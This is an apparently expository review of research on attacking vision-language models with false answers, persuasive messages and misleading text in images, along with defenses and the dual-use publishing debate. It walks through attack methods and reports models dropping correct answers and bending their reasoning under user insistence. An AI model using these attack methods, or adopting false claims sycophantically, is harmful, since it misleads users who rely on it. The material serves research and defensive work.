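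When it attacks a new chart, the generator receives a description of the chart, the question and the correct answer. For bar charts, it also receives five similar examples from the PlotQA part of AttackViz, even if the new chart comes from ChartQA or ChartX. For line charts, the selected setup used no examples. By the five criteria, the generator has no answer list, but it needs the correct answer and its prompt assumes charts. The language model that writes the false answers was not trained on PlotQA, but a smaller model that selects the examples was.

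| Test charts | Average fall in accuracy | New errors that match the planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 17.2 points | 29.5% |
| ChartQA | 11.5 points | 11.3% |
| ChartX | 12.3 points | 19.6% |

The altered charts also misled models on the other two datasets, with about two thirds of the effect they had on PlotQA. Predictions of the false answer transferred less well to ChartQA, where they were right for only about one in nine new errors. A tester who only wants to make models fail could therefore use the generator on ChartQA with some success, but one who needs a specific wrong answer would usually not get it, even on PlotQA.

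(The paper also reports that 11.7% of the answers on ChartQA that were originally correct changed to the planned answer. If those were only 11.3% of the new errors, more than all of the correct answers would have had to become wrong, so at least one of the two figures must be mistaken.)

People misread the altered charts too. In a study with 48 participants, those who saw misleading charts answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for those who saw the originals. (The abstract and the introduction of the paper give other figures for the difference, 20.2 and 13.3 points.)

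### Is the loss due to the examples or the questions?

The smaller effect on ChartQA and ChartX does not prove that examples from PlotQA are less useful there. The charts and questions differ as well, and they might be harder to attack with any examples. To separate the two explanations, let D(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on dataset B when the examples come from dataset A. The experiment gives

D(PlotQA, PlotQA) = 17.2 and D(PlotQA, ChartQA) = 11.5

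The loss from using another dataset's examples is

D(ChartQA, ChartQA) − D(PlotQA, ChartQA)

If ChartQA's own examples produced a fall of 12 points on ChartQA, using another dataset's examples would lose only half a point, and nearly all of the difference between the two datasets would come from the questions. If they produced a fall of 17 points, the examples would explain most of the difference. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues don't report this comparison because they had no ChartQA charts left to use as examples. Many of the charts had missing data, so they put all the usable ones into the test set.

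A control on PlotQA suggests that the examples matter less than the questions. The accuracy of InternVL-3.5-14B fell by 25.3 points when the generator chose the techniques, and by 22.7 points when a program applied the same number of suitable techniques at random. The generator's choice therefore added only 2.6 points, even with examples from the right dataset. If this also holds for other models, unsuitable examples can't explain a difference of 5 or 6 points in the average fall. They could still explain why the generator predicts the false answers less well, which the control didn't test because the random program makes no predictions.

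The effects of single techniques also point to the charts and questions.

| Technique | PlotQA | ChartQA | ChartX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D effect | 30.6 points | 55.1 points | 61.4 points |
| Inappropriate stacking of bars | 41.5 points | 17.2 points | 20.5 points |
| Bars drawn out of proportion | 18.8 points | 20.6 points | 23.0 points |

A technique can transfer well to other datasets even when the false answer planned for it does not. The 3D effect did far more damage on the two other datasets than on PlotQA, while stacking did much less. But when the 3D effect made a model fail on ChartQA, the model rarely gave the planned answer. Only 4.2% of the originally correct answers changed to it, compared with 10.7% on PlotQA.

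Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues attribute the differences to the types of question in each dataset. About 93% of the ChartQA questions in the test are look-ups, compared with about 5% in PlotQA, where most questions involve comparisons, extremes or several steps. The answer to a PlotQA look-up question is often a value, so the reader has to judge the height of a bar, while the answer in ChartQA is often a label, such as the month with the most part-time workers. A logarithmic scale makes values hard to judge but doesn't change which bar is tallest. On look-up questions, the logarithmic scale lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on PlotQA but only 7.5 points on ChartQA.

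How well a generator does can depend on the questions in a dataset, even if the photographs are the same. A generator that is good at making false answers by changing counts would do well on a dataset full of questions such as "How many cars are there?" but might do badly on one that asks which street has the most cars.

### Learning from one dataset's false answers

Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to resist misleading charts. Training on AttackViz examples from PlotQA raised its accuracy on the PlotQA part of the test from 41.66% to 52.17%. Accuracy rose for every technique, with the largest gain, 48.78 points, on charts with an inappropriate axis range.

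Little of this carried over to the other datasets. For the same technique, accuracy rose by 1.34 points on ChartQA but fell by 19.61 points on ChartX, where the model got worse on nine of the ten techniques. Its accuracy on ordinary charts also fell, by 10.89 points on PlotQA, 11.74 on ChartQA and 23.89 on ChartX. The model seems to have learned a way of answering that suits altered PlotQA charts rather than a better way to read charts. MCB showed a similar pattern after training on Gobbet's distractors, although in that case only the distractors changed, not the questions.

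### Labels that only some datasets have

General language models have removed the need for a list of answers, but a generator may still need information that only some datasets provide. For example, the prompt that Rodriguez and Rohrbach used to write distractors mentions no subject, but it relies on a category for each question and a crop of the relevant part of the image, made using the dataset's ground-truth bounding box.

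For the street photograph, someone would have to label the question as being about quantity and draw a box around the cars. Most datasets don't include such boxes. A tester could have a model draw them, but if a box left out the car behind the van, the generator might treat nine cars as the visible total.

### Specialist questions

A method can also work well for one kind of question and badly for another in the same dataset, as GroundAttack does across the six categories of MMStar. The table gives the accuracy of four models in two of these categories. "Random" means distractors drawn at random from the language model's candidates.

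| Model | Coarse perception: original | Coarse perception: GroundAttack | Science and technology: original | Science and technology: random | Science and technology: GroundAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 72.4% | 40.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 69.6% | 41.6% | 32.0% | 49.6% | 38.0% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 63.6% | 37.2% | 48.4% | 51.2% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 69.2% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 26.4% | 25.2% |

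Every model lost 26 to 37 points of accuracy on coarse perception, which concerns the picture as a whole. On science and technology, the two Qwen models lost none, and the smaller one gained 6 points. Zhang and colleagues write that GroundAttack generalizes well to this category, but only the results for the other two models support that.

Three of the four models did better on science questions with random candidates than with the original distractors. The language model apparently wrote science distractors that were easier to reject than the ones already in the test. Choosing the candidates that best match the picture helped, but it can't help much when the answer depends on a law or a value that the picture does not show. For example, the wrong answers "2 amperes" and "3 amperes" probably match a circuit diagram about equally well.

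AutoConverter remained more effective on MMMU's university-level questions, probably because tempting wrong answers in science come more from specific errors in concepts or reasoning than from similarity to a picture. Answers in specialist subjects are also harder to check, since the tester may not know whether a false answer about a cell is really false.

### Mistakes that come with the dataset

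How often a mistaken reference answer leads a generator to write a true answer depends on the type of question. If e is the share of reference answers that are wrong, and h is the chance that the generator then happens to write the correct answer, the share of supposedly false answers that are true for this reason is

e × h

Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong. On counting questions, the generator might choose the correct number in a quarter of those cases, which makes 4% × 0.25 = 1% of its answers true. On yes-or-no questions, the opposite of a wrong answer is always right, so h is 1 and the full 4% are true. The same generator can therefore have a higher error rate on a new dataset just because that dataset has more yes-or-no questions or more wrong reference answers.

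AttackViz shows that the scoring rules matter too. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues checked its 17,300 false answers and found 306 that the scoring program would still accept as correct. The program allows numbers to differ from the reference answer by up to 5%, because exact values are hard to read from a chart. If a bar stands for 200 cars, "206" counts as correct. The problem would not arise with ten cars, since even "11" is off by 10%. The same procedure produced all the false answers, but the share that would be accepted was 0.7% for PlotQA, 2.0% for ChartX and 4.6% for ChartQA.

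The check also found 87 cases in which a number was paired with a word, such as a numerical correct answer with a textual false one. All but one of these were in ChartQA and ChartX. The original procedure had no rule against such pairs, which rarely occurred on PlotQA.

### When the generator has to guess the truth

Most pictures have no reference answer, so a generator must determine what is true about a new photograph before it can write a false answer. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) describes a generator that does this. It produces questions with a false premise, meaning questions that take something untrue for granted. For the street photograph, such a question might ask for the color of the eleventh car when there are only ten.

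The system starts with an image and a type of premise. A multimodal model checks whether the image contains anything of that type and, if so, extracts it. If not, the model outputs "NO", and the system moves on to another image or type. The extracted content goes into a caption, which is the basis for the question. Because the system can skip images, it doesn't have to invent a premise when an image contains nothing suitable. But this doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. For example, if the model counts ten cars but has missed one, a question about the color of the eleventh car has a correct answer.

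The formula for mistaken reference answers also applies here, except that e is now the model's own error rate. If a model miscounts the cars in 20% of crowded photographs and h is still a quarter, 20% × 0.25 = 5% of the counts it offers as false would be true. For yes-or-no questions with the same error rate, the share would be 20%. The mistakes would also cluster in the difficult photographs, where a target model is most likely to be misled.

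Such mistakes can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose an image shows ten cars, but the generator counts nine and writes "10 cars" as the false answer. The target model first answers "9 cars", perhaps because it overlooks the same car, then changes its answer to "10 cars" when given the false answer. The tester would record that the model was right at first and was then misled, when the added text corrected it.

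Choosing a false count further from the model's count reduces this risk, as it does when an annotator has missed a car. Asking several models for the count helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

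## How false answers change what models say and how they reason

A tester who has an answer that really is false can put it to a model and compare the response with the model's earlier one. Suppose a model has correctly counted ten cars in the street photograph, and a user then says that there are fifteen. Four effects are possible, and some of them can occur together:

- The model changes its answer to a wrong one, which could be 12 as well as 15.
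- It adopts the supplied false answer and responds "15 cars".
- Its written reasoning bends towards the claim. For example, it reports five more cars in the distance, whatever number it gives in the end.
- It considers the claim and rejects it. It mentions the fifteen, counts again and still answers "10 cars".

The misleading rate measures the first effect, and the attack success rate measures the second. Detecting the other two requires reading the reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

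Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, sorted responses to a false claim by both reasoning and answer, which gives six outcomes. For the ten cars, they are:

| | Answers "10 cars" | Answers "15 cars" | Gives another wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning does not bend | resists the claim | adopts it only in the answer | makes a different mistake |
| Reasoning bends | recovers at the end | gives in completely | gives in only in the reasoning |

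The upper left cell is broader than the fourth effect, because it also contains responses that never mention the claim.

### Claims and hints put to older models

Dang and colleagues measured how false answers change what models say. They tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024, twelve open and five closed, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They used about 2,500 questions on which a false claim had misled at least six of the open models. Each misleading cue either stated the false answer explicitly or only hinted at it. GPT-4o wrote the hints from the image, the question and the options. They chose GPT-4o because hints from open models misled less often and people took about four minutes to write each hint.

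| Average misleading rate | All 17 models | Five closed models | Twelve open models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 67.19% | 61% | 6.97% |
| Implicit cues | 80.67% | 77% | 32.77% |

(The abstract also mentions an average above 86%, but that matches only the hardest questions, which had misled all twelve open models.)

Explicit cues overturned about 70% of the open models' correct answers on this test, compared with 65% on nine ordinary datasets. The difference is small, even though selecting questions that had already misled most of the open models should inflate their rates. The closed models, which were not used to select the questions, were only somewhat more resistant.

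Implicit cues misled models more often than explicit ones, even though they never state the false answer. This may be because an implicit cue can be a true general remark that still points to a wrong answer, so the model is less likely to reject it.

Many of the overturned answers were unstable to begin with. Dang and colleagues had four of the models answer the same questions 20 times each. For nearly half of the questions with high misleading rates, the model gave its most common response in less than about 62% of the attempts. A false claim may therefore often change an answer that the model would sometimes have got wrong anyway.

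### Persuasion on easy questions

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept only the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and any loss of accuracy equals the misleading rate.

For each question, the researchers chose as the false answer the wrong option that the models had given the highest average probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four kinds of message in support of it. One only insists on the false answer, one argues for it by misinterpreting details of the picture, one claims expertise, and one appeals to emotion. People checked the messages, and the researchers replaced the bad ones. The table shows accuracy after a single message for five of the models and the average for all eleven.

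| Model | Average | Insistence | Argument | Expertise | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| All eleven models | 51.7% | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

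On average, one message overturned about 48% of the correct answers, even though the questions were easy for all of these models. The most effective message varied by model. GPT-4o lost 74 points to plain insistence but only about 20 to an argument, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost far more to the argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest that closed models are especially vulnerable to repetition because they are trained to follow instructions, but the table supports this only for the two large ones. A strong model may be able to check an argument about visible details against the picture, which it can't do with bare insistence.

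Further messages in the same conversation lowered accuracy less than the first did. After four rounds, GPT-4o still had 66.5% of its answers right and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 79.4%.

A false claim can also lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that InternVL3-8B gave each option. Among the questions where the model kept its answer through all four rounds, the share on which it gave the correct option a probability above 99% fell from 84.9% to 38.8%. None of the four effects covers this loss of confidence, and a tester who sees only the answers would miss it.

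The researchers switched off the models' thinking mode, so their results say nothing about written reasoning.

### Reasoning that follows the claim

Islam and colleagues tested five models that write out their reasoning, using 462 questions from four datasets. They generated the false answers with simple rules. For yes-or-no questions about pathology images (PathVQA), the false answer was the opposite of the correct one. For mathematics problems with figures (MathVision) and questions that test for racial stereotypes (SB-Bench), it was a random wrong option. For clocks (ClockQA), a program usually swapped the hands, so that half past three became a quarter past six, and otherwise shifted the hour or the minutes. Swapping the hands produces a good false answer because people make the same mistake.

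The user stated the false answer flatly, offered it as a belief, expressed strong conviction, claimed authority or said that other people agreed. Only questions the model had answered correctly without pressure counted. Three language models labelled the reasoning and the answer. On a sample of 200 responses, their labels agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

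Adding up the paper's six outcomes gives a rate for each of the first three effects. The claim came with the question in the first three columns and after the model had answered in the last.

| Model | Any wrong answer | Supplied answer | Bent reasoning | Supplied answer, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 61.1% | 59.1% | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
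| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 43.5% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37.9% | 36.4% | 37.2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 18.8% | 16.1% | 17.8% | 22.7% |

(A separate count in the paper puts the share of supplied answers up to one point higher.)

The first three columns are almost the same. When a claim led to a wrong answer, that answer was nearly always the supplied one, and the claim had nearly always influenced the reasoning too. This is partly because about a third of the questions were yes-or-no questions, where the supplied answer is the only wrong one. The labels may also overstate the agreement, since the same language models judged the reasoning and the answer together and could have labeled unaffected reasoning as influenced because of the answer it reached.

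Models adopted the false answer without any sign of it in their reasoning in at most 0.5% of cases. The opposite case, where the reasoning shifted toward the false answer but the final answer was correct, was most common in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.3%. That share fell to 0.8% in the second-turn setting.

Flat statements were the most effective kind of pressure. On average, models adopted the false answer in 57.9% of cases after a flat statement, 45.1% after a claim of authority, and about 24% after an expression of strong conviction. GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 78.9% to 17.9% just because the user sounded more insistent. When Islam and colleagues reworded the messages, flat statements still ranked first and claims of authority second, but the ranking of the weaker kinds was less certain. GPT-4o's susceptibility to insistent messages fits this pattern only partly, since the insistent messages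 in that experiment were forceful as well as bare.

### Correct guesses

Reasoning bent most often on PathVQA, in 63.6% of cases on average, compared with 41.6% on MathVision and 15.9% on SB-Bench. When the claim came in a second turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning on PathVQA bent in 95.7% of cases. The ClockQA average of 52.6% means little because no model had read more than 17 of the clocks correctly, and Mistral Small 4 had read only one.

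Islam and colleagues interpret this as models talking themselves out of what they saw. Another explanation is that they had seen little in the first place. Claude had answered 94 of the 150 PathVQA questions correctly, or 63%, and a coin would get 50%. Suppose it knew the answer to some questions and guessed the rest. If k is the share it knew, then

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.63, so k is about 0.25

On this assumption, the model knew roughly 38 answers and guessed the other 56 correctly, so 60% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that gives up a lucky guess when a user contradicts it isn't ignoring visual evidence. The study kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, but on yes-or-no questions this filter removes only half of the guesses.

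When all five models answer a question correctly, their answers are less likely to be guesses. On 126 such questions, bent reasoning was less common in every model when the claim appeared in the first turn. The rate fell from 43.5% to 23.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 17.9% to 6.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but only from 61.4% to 54.6% for Mistral Small 4. Some models are therefore misled even on questions they can probably answer, and the rest of the effect depends on how hard the questions are.

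### Does the reasoning cause the wrong answer?

Islam and colleagues tested whether distorted reasoning causes a model's wrong answers or only occurs alongside them. They took questions on which a model had accepted the user's claim under all five kinds of pressure. They kept the image and the claim, replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the claim, and had the model write only the final answer. They could do this with three of the five models.

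On MathVision, 79.2% of the wrong answers became correct. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4.2 Reasoning recovered in almost every case, and GPT-5.4 mini in about half. On PathVQA, only 31.4% became correct.

Restoring the reasoning helped less on PathVQA than on mathematics, probably because a yes-or-no judgment about a tissue image has few steps to restore, whereas a mathematics answer depends on the steps before it. A model could also copy the right answer from the restored reasoning, but that should have worked equally well on PathVQA. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for reasoning on problems that need a derivation, and a much smaller one on questions that need few steps.

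Models used as graders also reject wrong answers less often when the answers come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adding explanations lowered the rejection rate across 14 models by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average.

### Describing the picture before reading the claim

A false claim might affect how a model interprets a picture, or only how it weighs the picture against the claim afterwards. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tried to distinguish these effects by changing when the model receives the text. Half of their 998 cases use pictures of strange scenes, and half use ordinary photographs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and a false sentence for each picture. For the strange scenes, the false sentence describes what people would normally expect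 to see.

In the main procedure, the model first sees the question but not the false sentence, and describes the picture. It then receives the question, the description and the false sentence, and chooses an answer. Its instructions are to favor the description when it is confident in it. The table covers the 499 strange scenes.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false text | Answers that adopt the false text | Accuracy, description first |
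|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 92.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 54.3% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 23.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 29.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 14.2% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 adopted the false sentence almost every time, but the other five models were more accurate with the false text than without it. The prompt with the text also instructed the model to give the image priority, which the image-only prompt did not, and even a false sentence can help a model work out what a strange picture is about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. It gained 44 points, although about half of its answers adopted the false text. (Separate prompts judged accuracy and adoption, and some answers counted as both.)

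The result for GPT-5.1 also depends heavily on the generator. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the strange scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. With vaguer versions of Gemini's sentences, it scored 39.1% and 48.3%, both better than with no text. A detailed false description may do much more harm than a vague one, though the versions also differed in how firmly they were worded.

Having GPT-5.1 describe the picture before it saw the false text raised its accuracy from 7.9% to 84.2%. When the text was also visible during the description, the two-step procedure still reached 63.7%. About 20 points of the gain therefore came from hiding the text, and most of the rest came from the second step and its instructions. For Kimi K2.5, hiding the text lowered the procedure's accuracy from 64.0% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL Instruct did best with the image and text together. The false text seems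 to distort how GPT-5.1 describes a picture, but this does not hold for multimodal models in general.

### False words in the picture

The success rates that *SceneTAP* reports for different models are also meaningful only when compared with the rates without an attack. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| | No attack | With misleading text in the image | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
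| Three open models | 26.04% | 56.58% | 30.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 15.83% | 33.79% | 18.0 points |

The attack success rate for the open models was 56.58%, but it was already nearly half that before the attack. On driving questions, LLaVA's rate was 65.6% with no attack. LLaVA is unlikely to have produced the planned false answers that often by chance, so the measure probably counts every wrong answer to an open-ended question as a success.

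The baseline also gives a rough estimate of the misleading rate, assuming that every response that already counted as a success still did under the attack. Out of every 100 responses from the open models, the attack then changed 30.5 of the remaining 74, or about 41%. For GPT-4o, it changed 18.0 of the remaining 84.2, or about 21%.

The models differed most on counting questions with two options. LLaVA's success rate rose from 16.3% to 65.0%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 2.4% to 15.3%. (For MiniGPT-v2, another of the open models, the paper lists identical figures for counting and for visual attributes, which suggests a copying error, so the averages for the open models may be slightly off.)

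### True but irrelevant words in the picture

Text in an image can mislead a model even if it is true. If a picture shows ten cars and a sign for 15 parking spaces, the sign doesn't contradict the count, but a model could mistake 15 for the answer. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from mathematics and university-level tests after an image generator had added something correct but irrelevant to each picture. People checked that the right answer stayed the same and kept 506 pictures. Only some of the additions resemble a possible answer, so the test covers more than the effect of supplied false answers.

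The main comparison is between ordinary models and versions trained further to write long reasoning. The additions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 6.3 points and that of its five reasoning versions by 8.1 to 12.8 points. Blur, noise and similar damage to the same pictures produced no such gap. Training a model to reason apparently made it no worse at perceiving the picture but more likely to use the wrong part of it.

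| Model | Loss of accuracy | Correct answers that mention the addition | Wrong answers that mention the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.3 points | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning version) | 12.8 points | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 1.2 points | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 4.0 points | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 points | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 points | 9.1% | 53.4% |

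Every model mentioned the addition more often when its answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that additions enter the reasoning and lead to mistakes. This is plausible, but a model may also mention more of what it sees, including the addition, when it is stuck on a hard problem. About a third of the two Qwen3-VL models' correct answers also mentioned the addition, so mentioning an irrelevant detail is often harmless.

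The gap between the two Qwen3-VL models is small, at 2.8 points or 14 of 506 pictures, but it agrees with Lai and Huang's results. They found that the Thinking version of a larger Qwen3-VL model adopted false text in 54.3% of cases, compared with 14.2% for the Instruct version. Islam and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and how often it was misled. Written reasoning makes some failures easier to detect, but there is little sign that it prevents them.

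### Resistance to false claims and to true ones

Warning a model is the easiest defense, but it helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to examine the image carefully and answer according to it. Accuracy after one persuasive message rose by 4.4 to 8.6 points in the four closed models, but GPT-4o mini still reached only 22.9%. Dang and colleagues tried several kinds of warning and still measured misleading rates of about 70%.

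Training works much better by the same measure. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their twelve open models on 2,000 examples outside the test set, half with explicit cues and half with implicit ones. The average misleading rate fell to 6.97% for explicit cues and 32.77% for implicit ones, and accuracy without cues rose by about 5 points. Training on explicit cues alone did little against implicit ones, so the models had partly learned to resist one type of sentence rather than to rely on the picture. Retraining on Gobbet's distractors had a similar limit.

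A low misleading rate can also mean that a model ignores everything a user says. For example, a model may count nine cars because it missed one behind a van. If it has learned to keep its first answer, it will still say nine when the user correctly says there are ten. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples in which the user is always wrong. The model then accepted false claims less often, but it also rejected true corrections. This training rewards keeping the first answer, which is easier to learn than checking the picture.

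Dang and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem. Before fine-tuning, a true cue corrected about 83% of wrong responses on nine datasets. After fine-tuning, it corrected 15.63% on a further test, SEED-Bench, while false cues overturned 7.02% of correct responses. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but true cues seem to have lost most of their effect.

Whether that is a good trade depends on who is usually right when the model and the user disagree. Suppose that in every disagreement exactly one of them is right, and that the model is right in a share a of cases. If m is the misleading rate and c the share of wrong responses that a true claim fixes, accuracy after the disagreement is

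a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × c

In Dang and colleagues' figures, hardening lowers m from 0.65 to 0.07 and c from 0.83 to 0.16. If the model is right in 80% of disagreements, accuracy rises from about 45% to 78%. If it is right in only 20%, accuracy falls from about 73% to 31%. The two versions are equally accurate when the model is right in about 54% of disagreements. Hardening would therefore help a model that counts cars for a careless user, but it could do harm if a pathologist is correcting the model's reading of a tissue sample. Testing a defense only with false claims overstates its benefit because it misses the fall in c.

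Pi and colleagues tried to teach models to distinguish misleading claims from corrective ones. They found that models changed their answers more readily when working from pictures than from text. When a written description containing the answer replaced the picture, the share of changed answers fell from 12.36% to 7.5% for GPT-4o and from 13.06% to 0.14% for a large InternVL2 model. Lowering the resolution of the pictures raised the share, which suggests that models defer more when they are less certain of what a picture shows. Pi and colleagues therefore trained a model on about 30,000 examples, covering both kinds of claim, to describe the picture, then judge whether the user's claim is misleading or corrective, and only then answer. They report that the trained model accepted false claims much less often without rejecting true ones too often.

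This resembles Lai and Huang's procedure, except that the user's claim is already in the prompt when the model writes its description. In five of the six models, their description-first procedure was less accurate with a true sentence than with a false one (79.4% against 84.2% for GPT-5.1). A sentence that gives the right answer should help, so the procedure may be discarding useful text. Flaws in the true sentences, which no one has audited separately, may also contribute.

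### Editing the words in the picture

A program can defend a model against misleading text in an image by changing the text before the model answers, without retraining the model. *QuISE* first tested which changes help, using 600 images with misleading text and two open models. Accuracy averaged 88.92% without the text and 57.08% with it. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy only to 64.64%. Changing its meaning, which included deleting it, raised accuracy to 86.57%, so the models were responding to what the text said rather than how it looked.

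The defense built on this works as follows:

1. The target model reads the text in the image and selects the parts that could influence its answer to the question.
2. A program makes two copies of the image and replaces those parts with words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture, using different words in each copy.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the two answers agree, that answer is final. If they differ or are unusable, the model's answer to the original image stands.

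In the street photograph, the defense might replace the false "15 cars" with "violin" in one copy and "cinnamon" in the other. If the model answers "10 cars" for both copies, that becomes the final answer. If the question is what the sign says, the model gives a different answer for each copy, so the defense keeps the original answer. Without this rule, the defense would prevent the model from reading text in images.

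On 8,558 attacked images and four models, including GPT-4.1 mini, the method corrected 67.9 to 75.0% of the errors caused by the misleading text and made 0.5 to 1.1% of the correct answers wrong. In the earlier example with 100 street photographs, the false count turned 28 correct answers into wrong ones and left 56 correct answers. At these rates, the defense would correct 19 to 21 of the 28 and make fewer than one of the 56 wrong, raising accuracy from 56% to about 75 or 76%, compared with 80% without false text.

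The harm rate comes only from images with misleading added text, so it doesn't measure what happens when the text is true and the model misreads the picture. If a sign correctly gives the number of cars as ten, but the model counts nine when that text is changed, both copies produce "9 cars". Because the two answers agree, the defense replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

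## The same generators in the hands of testers and attackers

The false answers that researchers write to measure these effects would work just as well for an attacker. If a researcher generates "15 cars" to see whether a model keeps to its correct count of ten, an attacker can use the same answer to change that count. Researchers call such tools dual-use because they can both protect and harm, and they disagree about how much of a dual-use tool to publish.

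### Why publishing a generator could do harm

According to the dual-use argument, publishing a generator can do harm because its output does not depend on the user's purpose and publication makes attacks easier.

A teacher who needs wrong options for an exam, a tester and an attacker can all send a language model the same request and get the same wrong answer, such as "15 cars". The request doesn't show what the answer is for, so a developer can hardly train the model to help the teacher and refuse the attacker. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they added an instruction to their chart generator that described misleading designs as attacks and prohibited them. In three setups, the generator had produced usable misleading designs in 98.8%, 90.1% and 72.7% of cases, and the instruction changed none of these figures. They think the examples of misleading charts in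 two of the prompts outweighed the instruction, and that the request in the third looked like ordinary chart design.

The premise about purpose holds for a single answer but less well for a whole generator. For example, much of AutoConverter's process is checking that its distractors are wrong, a step that is of little use to an attacker.

Publishing a generator could help attackers who couldn't design a good one themselves. It could also let them produce false answers much faster than by hand, since writing 10,000 at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. But the added risk should be judged against what attackers can do without the publication, and they can already ask a general language model for wrong answers.

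Even if both premises hold, the argument doesn't settle whether to publish. Almost any description of a weakness can do harm, so someone still has to weigh that harm against the benefit to defenders.

### Why defenders want the generator

The case for publishing is that defenders can't measure or repair a weakness they can't reproduce. Jain and colleagues write in their survey of attacks that building defenses and auditing deployed systems requires understanding how attacks succeed. A hospital can't learn from a published average how often its own model would be misled by a false claim about its own scans. To measure that, it needs false answers to its own questions, which no public test set contains.

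Researchers also need to be able to repeat attacks in order to correct inflated claims about them. *Omni-Attack* re-ran earlier attacks that alter a picture so that a model describes the wrong object. Earlier evaluations had counted an attack as successful even if the model's description included the real object as well as the false one. When *Omni-Attack* counted only descriptions that included just the false object, success rates were substantially lower than the original papers had reported.

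A defender who can measure a weakness can't always repair it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Shevlane and Dafoe ask when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They argue that this depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, and whether defenders can fix the weakness. Disclosing a software flaw often favors defense, because the developer can usually issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, and write that the balance will vary between scientific fields.

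Training can partly protect models against false claims, but it often makes them resist true corrections too. The outlook is worse for altered pictures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that current models remain vulnerable to the same basic attacks as ten years ago, and they expect this to continue. If they are right, attackers will be able to use published methods long before defenders can fix the weakness.

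A company that measures how easily its model fails can stop presenting the model's answers as authoritative. It can also show users the model's reasoning, because a model fooled by an altered picture sometimes mentions things that users can't see in it.

### Writing, altering and delivering

An attack that uses false answers involves up to three steps: writing the answer, altering the input until a model gives that answer, and getting the input to the model. A generator usually only writes the answer.

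For questions about text in pictures, *Omni-Attack* gives a language model the question, the correct answer and a few lines of ordinary instructions, and the model returns one wrong answer. The prompt contains no examples, and the program doesn't revise the answer. Altering the picture takes far more work. The program adjusts the pixels over 1,000 steps, using several public models as stand-ins for the target. On a set of text-reading questions, the attack succeeded in 38.5% of cases on GPT-4o and 19.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. When the program altered the whole picture instead of only the part the question was about, the rates fell to 1.5% and 0%.

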